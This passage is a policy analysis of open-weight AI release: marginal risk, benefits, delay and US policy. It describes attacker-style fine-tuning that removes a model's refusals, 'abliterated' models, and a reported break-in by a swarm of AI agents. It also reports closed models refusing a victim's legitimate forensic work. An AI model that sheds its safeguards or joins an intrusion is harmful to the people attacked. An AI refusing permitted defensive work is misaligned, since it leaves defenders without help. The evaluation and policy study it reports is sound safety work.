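By early 2025 the marginal-risk criterion had wide support. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had applied it in a 2024 report on open weights, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* reported a "high-level consensus" in favor of evaluating the risks of openness this way.

The 2026 edition is less favorable to the marginal risk criterion. Bengio and colleagues call it "one approach" and give two reasons for caution: a model's effect after release depends heavily on circumstances that are hard to predict, and a series of releases can add up to a large increase in danger even if each one adds an acceptable amount. They don't reject the criterion, but they say that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, including what attackers could achieve by fine-tuning.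 Under that recommendation, a developer could not skip the evaluation by pointing to a similar model that is already public.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran tests of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its first two open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain to stop refusing.

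Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked their own company's model. They played an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. They then made one version as capable as they could in biology by training it to search the web and giving it specialist data, such as laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find. They trained another on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

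In biology, OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. On OpenAI's main biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. It generally outscored the open models, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at spotting errors in published procedures, and level with all three on long written answers about biological threats. It clearly beat them on a new test that used procedures unavailable online. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing and about the same as o3.

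In computer security the extra training made little difference. The model never did better than o3, and neither could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues compared the model only with o3, so this part of the study did not measure what gpt-oss added to what existing open models could already do.

They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open models, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI's decision to publish also depended on whether the model reached the company's "High" risk level in biology, which means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level, and its internal safety group concluded that even the altered gpt-oss stayed below it.

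The study's design biases its estimate of marginal risk in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so those models could probably do more than their scores suggest, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained to comply with every request, as a stand-in for what attackers might get by tricking the public version. OpenAI's customers can't use the specially trained version, so the comparison overstates the danger from closed models and understates what gpt-oss added. The study might also underestimate the risk because real attackers might find better data or build better software around the model than the researchers did.

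The comparison also relied only on test scores, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in other ways, such as how easily people can run and fine-tune them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If its scores matched those of a model that needed a rack of such processors, the comparison would show no marginal risk, even though far more people could misuse the OpenAI model.

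OpenAI had an interest in the result and made the decision itself, but it let three outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, critique its method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A test score measures what a model can answer, but not whether its answers help people carry out a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory, in the largest published trial of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous content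 switched off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The groups differed more in the detailed results. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most visibly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from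 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is decent evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist in two months. It is weak evidence for any stronger claim, because so few people in either group completed the three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the tasks.

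A crude calculation shows how much the remaining uncertainty matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a novice causes a disaster with a harm of 5,000, in the same invented units as before, and that this chance is proportional to novices' success at a typical laboratory task. At the central estimate, AI multiplies the chance by 1.42, which adds 21 to the expected harm. At the ends of the plausible range, AI removes 13 or adds 81. The trial's results could therefore support either approving or refusing a model with a benefit of 50.

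The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. In 2025 the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and named the wrong materials, which held participants back when they assembled DNA. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. They also expect people to become better at getting help from AI, and say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Because open-weight models are now so close behind closed ones, the open-weight models of late 2026 are probably much better than any model the participants used. This doesn't show that the newer models would help a novice make a virus, and finding out would require running the trial again.

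The trial's baseline also makes its results hard to apply to open-weight release. Hong and colleagues measured what closed models add to using the internet without AI, which few people still do. To find the marginal risk of a new open model, they would need to give one group that model and the other group the best models already available.

### How small additions accumulate

Under a hypothetical rule, officials approve any release that raises the total risk by no more than 15% over its level after the previous release. If ten developers publish models one after another and each raises the risk by 10%, all ten comply. But the increases compound, so the final risk is 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6, times the starting level.

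| Release | Risk afterwards | Added by this release | Within 15% of the previous level? | Within 15% of the starting level? | Below a ceiling of 200? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 121 | 11 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 161 | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | 214 | 19 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | 259 | 24 | Yes | No | No |

If every developer used the full 15%, the risk would quadruple after ten releases. Even when each release adds only 10%, the additions grow, and the tenth release adds more than twice as much harm as the first. Officials could limit each addition to 15 units instead of 15%, and the sixth release, which adds 16, would then fail. But that would only slow the increase, since developers could keep adding 15 units indefinitely.

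This is the main objection to marginal risk as a rule for release. Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues raised it, and they did so in the paper that found the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small. They warned that a series of releases could push open models to dangerous levels without any single clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

Measurement error makes the drift worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests had margins of error of several percentage points. A developer whose model scores three points above the last one can therefore honestly report no clear difference. If five developers in a row do this, the fifth model scores 15 points above the starting point without anyone having reported an increase.

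Supporters of the criterion can answer that the arithmetic assumes nothing else changes between releases. Kapoor and colleagues included the ease of defending among their steps because people respond to new threats. If each release raises the risk by 10% and better defences then cut it by 9%, the risk ends up almost exactly where it began. That may be realistic for software, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but it seems less so for biology, where new vaccines and better surveillance take years. Officials who accept this reply would also have to confirm that defences had improved before approving the next release.

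### A fixed baseline or an absolute ceiling

One remedy is to compare every new model with the state of the world on a fixed date. In the table, a limit of 15% above the starting level stops the drift at the second release. Officials can still use comparative tests, which are easier than estimating total risk, and can keep old models on file for the comparisons.

Under a fixed baseline, however, the first developer uses up most of the allowance, and the second is refused although its model adds only slightly more risk. Developers would therefore have reason to hurry. The baseline also goes out of date. If a foreign company publishes a model that takes the risk to 150, a domestic model that adds nothing to this would still fail, and the country would give up that model's benefits without becoming any safer. Officials could move the baseline date forward, but doing so after every release would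 bring back the rule that allowed the drift.

The other remedy is a safety limit, a ceiling on absolute risk that applies whatever the starting level of risk. With a ceiling of 200, the table's eighth release fails. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set such limits for themselves. It cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that work on a system presenting catastrophic risks should stop until people can manage those risks.

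Tse and colleagues apply the idea to open weights. They set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, and "yellow lines" that give early warning. To judge how close a model is to a line, they consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could withstand the result. They argue that the warning should come at a lower level of capability for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still step in after release.

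A ceiling requires officials to estimate the total risk, which is much harder than ranking two models on the same test. As models improve, developers may find it impossible to show that their models fall below it. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. If the same doubt arose over an open-weight model, the decision on whether to release it would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

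A ceiling also becomes less useful once a public model from elsewhere exceeds it, because blocking an equally dangerous model then achieves little. An exception for models that add nothing new would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the marginal test above the ceiling, where mistakes do the most harm. Officials could keep the exception narrow, for example by requiring the developer to show that an attacker could already get the same capability as cheaply and easily from the existing model.

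For releases well below the ceiling, the comparison with existing models is still useful because it keeps officials from blaming a new model for harm that would happen anyway. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss combined the two tests in roughly this way, which seems sounder than relying on either alone.

### When developers cite one another

Developers also help set the baseline against which others judge their releases. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI says it first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. The two added models' scores supported the finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could cite it as a comparison too.

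OpenAI was right to include the new models in its comparison, because anyone could download them and leaving them out would have exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But under this practice, a careless company that publishes a dangerous model without testing it lowers the standard for every careful company that follows. Each company can justify its own release by pointing to the others, so none has to defend the level of risk they have reached together.

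The problem is worse when developers count releases that have not happened yet. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and expected harm will rise by 50 whether one or both publish. Each company expects the other to publish anyway, so it calculates its own marginal risk as zero. Both publish, and the harm rises by 50, but neither accepts any responsibility for it. If each had expected the other to hold back, each would have calculated a marginal risk of 50 and might have held back too.

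Officials can prevent this by comparing each new model only with models that are already public. They would then hold the first company to publish responsible for the full 50. They could also assess similar models together and make one decision for the group, which would let them see the full 50 directly. Group assessment would delay some developers until others are ready, and it works only for companies that the government can regulate.

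## Marginal benefit: what innovation and research gain from open weights

The marginal benefit of a release is what it adds to the benefits already available from closed models, existing open models or restricted access. Model A has a total benefit of 100 and, if most of its misuse would happen anyway, a marginal risk of 15. But if its users could get 90 of that 100 from a cheap interface or an existing open model, publishing the weights adds only 10. The release then does more harm than good, although it would look excellent to officials who compared its total benefit of 100 with its marginal risk of 15.

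The benefits and risks of a release also need to be measured against the same baseline. A developer can make almost any release look good by comparing its benefits with those of closed models and its risks with those of open ones. If an existing open model is so similar that the new one adds no danger, the new one probably adds little benefit either. There are exceptions, since a model could be far better than its predecessors at translating Welsh and no better at chemistry. Exceptions are rarer in computer security, because the ability to attack software is closely tied to the ability to defend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) treats it as an open question whether developers can filter training data to limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

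### Cheap models and the savings people forgo

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates the savings from open models using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models through one interface. The paper combines prices and usage from May to September 2025 with the models' scores on public tests. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), and open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. On a test of graduate-level science, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. Yet closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed and 96% of the revenue.

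Competition between hosts explains much of the price gap. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5 on OpenRouter, whereas 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. This part of the benefit does depend on publishing the weights, because a developer that keeps them private can decide who sells the model and for how much.

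Nagle and Yue then simulated users switching from closed to open models. For every closed model in every week, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a given test, and if they found one, they moved all the closed model's usage to it. Spending fell by about 71% in the median case. Applied to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion, that reduction would have saved users $24.8 billion in 2025.

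The $24.8 billion is a poor measure of what open weights added, because nobody received it and users could have saved some of it by switching from one closed model to another. Nagle and Yue also calculated the reverse case, in which open models are removed and their users move to the cheapest closed model that performs at least as well. Those users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, or 1.0% to 3.5% of the market. This is much closer to the marginal benefit of open models as a class. The amount is small partly because fewer people used open models, and partly because companies such as Google sold cheap closed substitutes.

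The smaller estimate is probably too low, however. It assumes closed models' prices would stay the same without open competitors, although Nagle and Yue think that competition likely holds those prices down. If closed models would have cost 5% more without it, and people had bought just as much, users would have paid about $1.7 billion extra, which is more than the top of the range. The 5% is hypothetical, and the study gives no way to tell whether the true figure is zero or 20%. Nagle and Yue also leave out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned versions, and whatever developers learn from one another's models. Much of this isn't possible through an ordinary interface, so the study is least informative about the benefits that depend most on having the weights.

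Use of open models has since grown quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives figures from the company's own gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a later figure from the same gateway.

| Period | Marketplace | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
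|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | OpenRouter | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| April 2026 | Vercel | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| 22 August 2026 | Vercel | 62% | Not given | Constellation Research |

Open models' share on OpenRouter has reached 69%, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog. Users' actual savings are therefore probably much larger than in 2025. But the price advantage is smaller for the most capable open models. Vercel reports that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which accounted for nearly all new spending on open models in July, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

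These shares also overstate what publishing the weights adds. Vercel counts models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which all serve their own models at scale. Someone who buys Kimi K3 from Moonshot by the token uses it through an interface. Moonshot could sell the same service while keeping the weights private, though perhaps at a higher price if no other host could compete.

The size of the savings from open models depends on why so many buyers still pay for closed ones. The savings are real and may still come if buyers don't know about the alternatives, but much of them never existed if closed models are better in ways the tests miss. Nagle and Yue list explanations of both kinds and say they can't separate them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with equal test scores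 but accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used. They take this as a sign of differences the scores don't capture. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* similarly says that many improvements in the newest closed models don't seem to show up on public tests at all. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey gives scores of 83.4% for GPT-5.5 and 67.9% for the best open model on one demanding test of work by AI agents.

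Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, yet in July they spent 65% of their money on Anthropic's models. Many of them presumably thought the models were worth the price. Switching may be harder elsewhere. In a 2026 survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers said they used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed missing tools and support as well as the quality of the models.

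An official deciding whether to block a release has to consider how quickly another model would replace it. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of models on the market rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, and none of the ten most used at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. Blocking an ordinary open model might deprive its would-be users of a few months of slightly cheaper or better service, but they would lose far more if the blocked model were the first open one that could do some valuable job.

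Many of these estimates come from people with an interest in the result. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and he presented the paper on its website in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025). Meta commissioned the foundation's own study, announced in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Linux Foundation, 2025). The $35.1 billion market estimate builds on a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in OpenRouter, worked with the company to publish a study of its traffic, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, used the same traffic data. Demirer's co-authors include employees of Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to both open and closed models.

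Many of the studies draw on the same marketplace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Nagle and Yue deserve credit for publishing the small estimate beside the large one.

### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible through an ordinary interface. The table sets out three kinds, with what a developer could offer instead of publishing.

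| Research | What having the weights allows | What restricted access could replace |
|---|---|---|
| How a model reaches its answers (interpretability) | Reading and changing the numbers inside the model | Most of it, if outsiders can work on a copy held on the developer's computers |
| Whether safeguards survive tampering | Retraining the model in any way an attacker might | Part of it, through an interface that allows fine-tuning |
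| Repeating an experiment | Using exactly the same model years later | Most of it, if the developer keeps old versions available |

Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1 as an example of the benefits of publishing weights, because its release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable of its time. They also note that several studies of how fine-tuning defeats safeguards used developers' fine-tuning interfaces, so those researchers could demonstrate the weakness without the weights. But they could not have tried every method available to an attacker, and the developer could have stopped them at any point.

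Researchers can repeat experiments on closed models only if the developer cooperates. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was right to withdraw it, but no one can repeat those tests now unless OpenAI supplies the old version. An archive of old versions for researchers would solve this fairly cheaply.

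Independence is harder to provide. Under restricted access, the developer chooses who may study its model and on what terms, and it has little reason to admit its harshest critics. A public body could choose the researchers instead, and then most of the work in the table could go ahead without publishing the weights. That arrangement would still suit a few dozen well-connected groups better than a student in Nairobi with an unusual idea. No one knows how much science loses by excluding such students, though open-source software offers some reason to think the loss is real.

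Researchers can also often start with an older open model instead of a new one when they study how a network stores facts or how quickly fine-tuning weakens refusals. A new release adds the most when the answer might change as models become more capable. For example, researchers might know that a method for detecting deception works on weak models but not whether it works on strong ones.

Some research questions can't be answered from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues describe several experiments in which removing biological material from the training data greatly reduced what a model knew about dangerous topics, whereas OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Researchers struggle to explain the difference because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. Publishing those details would help more than publishing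 another set of weights, and would carry much less risk.

Counting safety research as a benefit of open weights is partly circular. Much of the work that Casper and colleagues call for, such as tamper-resistant safeguards, addresses problems that are far worse for published models than for closed ones. That research is valuable because open models exist, and it would be odd to credit a release with helping to solve a problem it had enlarged. Interpretability is different, since a method developed on an open model may also help people understand closed ones. Access to weights also serves people who only want to remove a model's refusals. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing.

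### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The attacker, a swarm of AI agents, then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

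After OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to read the log, work out the order of events and identify which credentials the agents had touched. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work, which involved submitting the attacker's real commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and, by its own estimate, finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing events with open models when the two companies made contact.

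GLM-5.2 added a great deal compared with the closed models that Hugging Face tried. Its advantage over restricted access to a closed model is less clear. Hugging Face does not say whether it asked Anthropic for an exemption, and a provider could avoid the refusals by approving security teams before an attack. Credentials would still leave the organization, however, and for a hospital or a bank that might matter more than the refusals.

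The case also does not show how much the newest open model improved on older ones. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only the month before, and Hugging Face does not report testing an earlier model on the same log. If a model from 2025 could have done the job in a day instead of a few hours, the marginal benefit of GLM-5.2 was the time saved. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on people sharing open models. A small firm would probably have needed outside help whichever model it used.

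The incident is weak evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because the agents that broke in were running on OpenAI's closed models. An attacker could use GLM-5.2 as freely as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face advised defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an emergency, and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the incident in favour of open models but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

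### Whether open weights spread power

Advocates of open weights often value them more for keeping a few companies from controlling AI than for saving money. Published weights do weaken one kind of control, the power to cut off people's access. In 2026, export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. Vercel reports that total use of the model on its gateway recovered soon after it returned, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. A company with its own copy of an open model would have had no interruption. The Cato Institute argues more generally that open models limit a government's ability to interfere with access to information and services. An official who fears a dangerous model might conclude from the same episode that closed models are safer, because someone can switch them off.

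Critics reply that only rich organizations can train or run the largest models, so releasing weights gives power to only a few more companies. They are right about training. Nagle and Yue found that all the heavily used models in their data, open or closed, came from companies, not universities, non-profits or individuals. In July 2026, after months of growth in open models, the four largest developers of leading models still received 89% of spending on Vercel's gateway, down from at least 93% in the previous seven months.

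The reply is weaker for running models. Most people lack the hardware to run the largest open models, but they can pay a host by the token and switch hosts if one raises its price or imposes rules they dislike. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of companies offering this hosting rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and most of them mainly served open models. Publishing weights can therefore spread control over a model's use even when it doesn't spread the ability to build the next one.

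That arrangement lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness to a developer cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be publishing for longer-term reasons. They can stop when those reasons disappear, and Meta has already kept its most advanced model closed. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* adds that if open developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones (distillation), they depend on the spending of the companies they are supposed to keep in check. It also suggests that the Chinese state may support some open developers. The essay presents both points as uncertain, and neither would reduce the freedom of someone who already has the weights.

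The newsletter Interconnects forecasts that a handful of companies will dominate the most advanced models, much as a few dominate cloud computing, while the value created around open models will be larger in total but spread over many firms. If that forecast is right, open weights will spread income more widely than control of the strongest systems. How much a single release spreads power depends largely on who else has already published. The first strong model from a new developer may spread it quite a lot, but a fifth similar model from an established developer adds little.

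### Thin benefits and rare disasters

Officials who want to add up these benefits lack figures that measure them directly. Downloads are easy to count, and Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face for gpt-oss-120b. But the total doesn't show how many of those copies people used, or whether access through an interface would have worked just as well.

Benefits also tend to be small for each person and to arrive soon. If Model A's benefit of 100 consists of 0.001 for each of 100,000 users, no single user has much reason to write to a legislator about it, though a company that hosts the model might. Most of the gain comes within months, before people move on to newer models. On Vercel's gateway, models that were not available six months earlier processed 81% of the tokens in July 2026. The worst harms are rare and may come years after the release, when the officials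 who approved it have left office. Some harms are common and appear early, such as fake sexual images, which officials can count almost as soon as a new image generator appears.

People who must justify a decision tend to rely on what they can count. Before any disaster, this probably favours release, because they can count prices and downloads but not a disaster that hasn't happened. Afterward the bias may reverse, because one terrible event is easier to describe at a hearing than 100,000 small savings. Officials could correct for some of this by asking a developer to name the users whom an interface, an older open model or vetted access would not serve, and to estimate what each group would gain from release. A good answer would name a specific user, such as a hospital without reliable internet, rather than "the innovation ecosystem".

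A good record of past releases is weak evidence that release is worthwhile. If the earlier figures for Model A are treated as marginal, release is worthwhile at the assumed 1% chance of disaster. At 3%, the expected harm rises from 60 to 160, which exceeds the benefit of 100, so release is a mistake. If officials approve ten such models, each with an independent chance of disaster, they will see no disaster 90% of the time if that chance is 1%, and 74% of the time if it is 3%. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at 1% as at 3%. It would take about 113 such releases for the record to be ten times as likely at 1% as at 3%.

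## Irreversible release and the decision to wait for evidence

Officials or the developer can hold a model back for a few months and test it before deciding whether to release it. The developer can still publish the weights later, but can't take them back once they are published. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This value can make waiting better even when immediate release would do more good than harm.

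### A choice in two periods

Suppose an open-weight model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods of, say, six months. The model is dangerous with probability p, in which case releasing it causes harm of 80. By the end of the first period, testers will know for certain whether it is dangerous.

Releasing now is worth 20 − 80p, the benefit of both periods minus the expected harm. A developer who waits gives up the first period's benefit and releases only if the model turns out to be safe, so waiting is worth 10(1 − p). Releasing now is better only if 20 − 80p > 10 − 10p, which means p is below 1/7, or about 14%.

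Officials who considered only whether to release the model now or never would approve it at any p below 1/4, the point at which the expected harm equals the benefit of 20. If p is 20%, for example, releasing now is worth 4, but waiting is worth 8. Waiting is the better choice for any p between 1/7 and 1/4, even though immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

Much of this caution comes from irreversibility. Suppose the developer instead offers the same model through an interface and withdraws it after one period if it proves dangerous, which limits the harm to 20. A dangerous model then brings 10 in benefit and 20 in harm, instead of 20 and 80, so launching now is worth 20 − 30p. Launching now is better than waiting whenever p is below 1/2. If p is 30%, a developer could reasonably offer the model through an interface immediately but not publish its weights.

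Offering access through an interface also reduces the benefit lost by waiting. If the interface supplied 8 of the first period's 10 units of benefit without adding harm, publishing the weights immediately would be better only if p were below 1/35, or about 3%.

### What a delay has to reveal

These figures assume perfect tests. Suppose the tests detect only a share q of dangerous models but never flag a safe one. The developer then releases the dangerous models that the tests miss, each at a net loss of 70 (a benefit of 10 and a harm of 80), and the limit on p becomes 1/(7q). If the tests detect half of the dangerous models, the limit is 2/7. Immediate release stops being worthwhile at 1/4, which is below that limit, so the best choice is to release either at once or never. In this example, waiting can be the best choice only if the tests detect more than four in seven dangerous models.

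The value of a delay therefore depends on what testers can learn before it ends. In August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

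Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to discover new ways of misusing a model. Epoch AI published its work on the model's Firefox attacks, which cost roughly $1,000 each, on 29 October, about two months after the delay was due to end. This finding might not have changed Z.AI's decision, because Z.AI already suspected that the model had such skills, but officials who relied on a two-week delay would have had to decide without it.

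### A rival that may publish anyway

Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will publish an equal model in the first period, whatever the developer does. If the rival publishes a dangerous model, the harm of 80 happens anyway, so only half of the expected harm depends on the developer's choice. Releasing now is then worth 20 − 40p. Waiting is still worth 10(1 − p), so releasing now is better when p is below 1/3, up from 1/7.

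This calculation includes the harm the rival would cause anyway but leaves out the benefit the rival would supply. If an equal model is already public, many people who would have used the developer's model can use that one instead. Suppose the rival's model would supply half the benefit. If there is an even chance that the rival publishes, the developer's release adds an expected benefit of 7.5 in each period instead of 10, and the limit falls to 3/13.

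| Situation | Releasing now beats waiting if p is below |
|---|---|
| Open weights, no rival | 1/7 (14%) |
| Closed model that the developer can withdraw | 1/2 (50%) |
| Possible rival that would supply none of the benefit | 1/3 (33%) |
| Possible rival that would supply half of the benefit | 3/13 (23%) |
| Possible rival that would supply all of the benefit | 1/7 (14%) |

If the rival would supply all of the benefit, the limit is the same as if there were no rival. The developer's choice makes no difference when an identical model is public anyway, so the developer should decide as if the rival will not release its model.

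A rival's model justifies a faster release only when it would bring a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. This can happen if, for example, the rival's licence forbids commercial use, since honest companies will obey it and criminals won't. A developer who cites a rival to justify releasing faster should have to show such a difference.

### The question in Executive Order 14110

The US government first formally took up the question in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about open weights and report to the president on their benefits, risks and implications, with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, requested comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published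 its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

The study covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Such tasks included helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

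NTIA itself pointed out that this definition missed a good deal. People make fake sexual images with models much smaller than those it covers, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests.

### Restrict, monitor or leave alone

NTIA compared three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights through bans, export controls, licences or mandatory staged release. It could let publication continue while it monitored the models and built up its ability to respond. Or it could leave open models alone, perhaps encouraging them with subsidies.

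The argument for restricting the release of weights was that criminals and hostile states would find it harder to adapt powerful models. But restriction would also slow research, including safety research, and make advanced models less transparent. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would remain even if the United States restricted them. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

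Leaving open models alone would burden developers least and might help academic researchers regain ground lost to companies. NTIA objected that the government would then learn little about the risks as they developed and would depend on industry to detect them. Monitoring, however, would cost the government a lot, burden small companies and possibly require them to disclose trade secrets. If officials did it badly, they would spend the money without reducing the risk.

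NTIA recommended monitoring because it judged the evidence of marginal risk too weak either to justify restrictions in 2024 or to rule them out for the future. It added that a ban would prevent some evidence from being gathered, because researchers and regulators learn about open models partly by using them.

That last argument reverses the usual case for waiting. In the two-period example, tests reveal the danger while the weights are still private. If people can learn about a danger only after release, they learn nothing by holding the weights back and lose the first period's benefit. NTIA's argument is strongest for effects on society, such as how schools or banks would use a model, which no laboratory test can show. It is weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, because testers can measure much of the relevant skill before release or by testing a closed model of similar ability.

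NTIA said that its policy preserved the option to restrict open-weight models, but it did so only for capabilities that nobody had yet published. Once a model's weights are released, the government can no longer control what that model can do. Developers can keep releasing models while the government waits to decide on restrictions.

Waiting for evidence before restricting release probably did little harm in July 2024. NTIA had found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. For models like those, p was low, and the two-period example also favours immediate release when p is low. It was unclear whether officials would notice in time when p rose. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models. It also said that the government could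 not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

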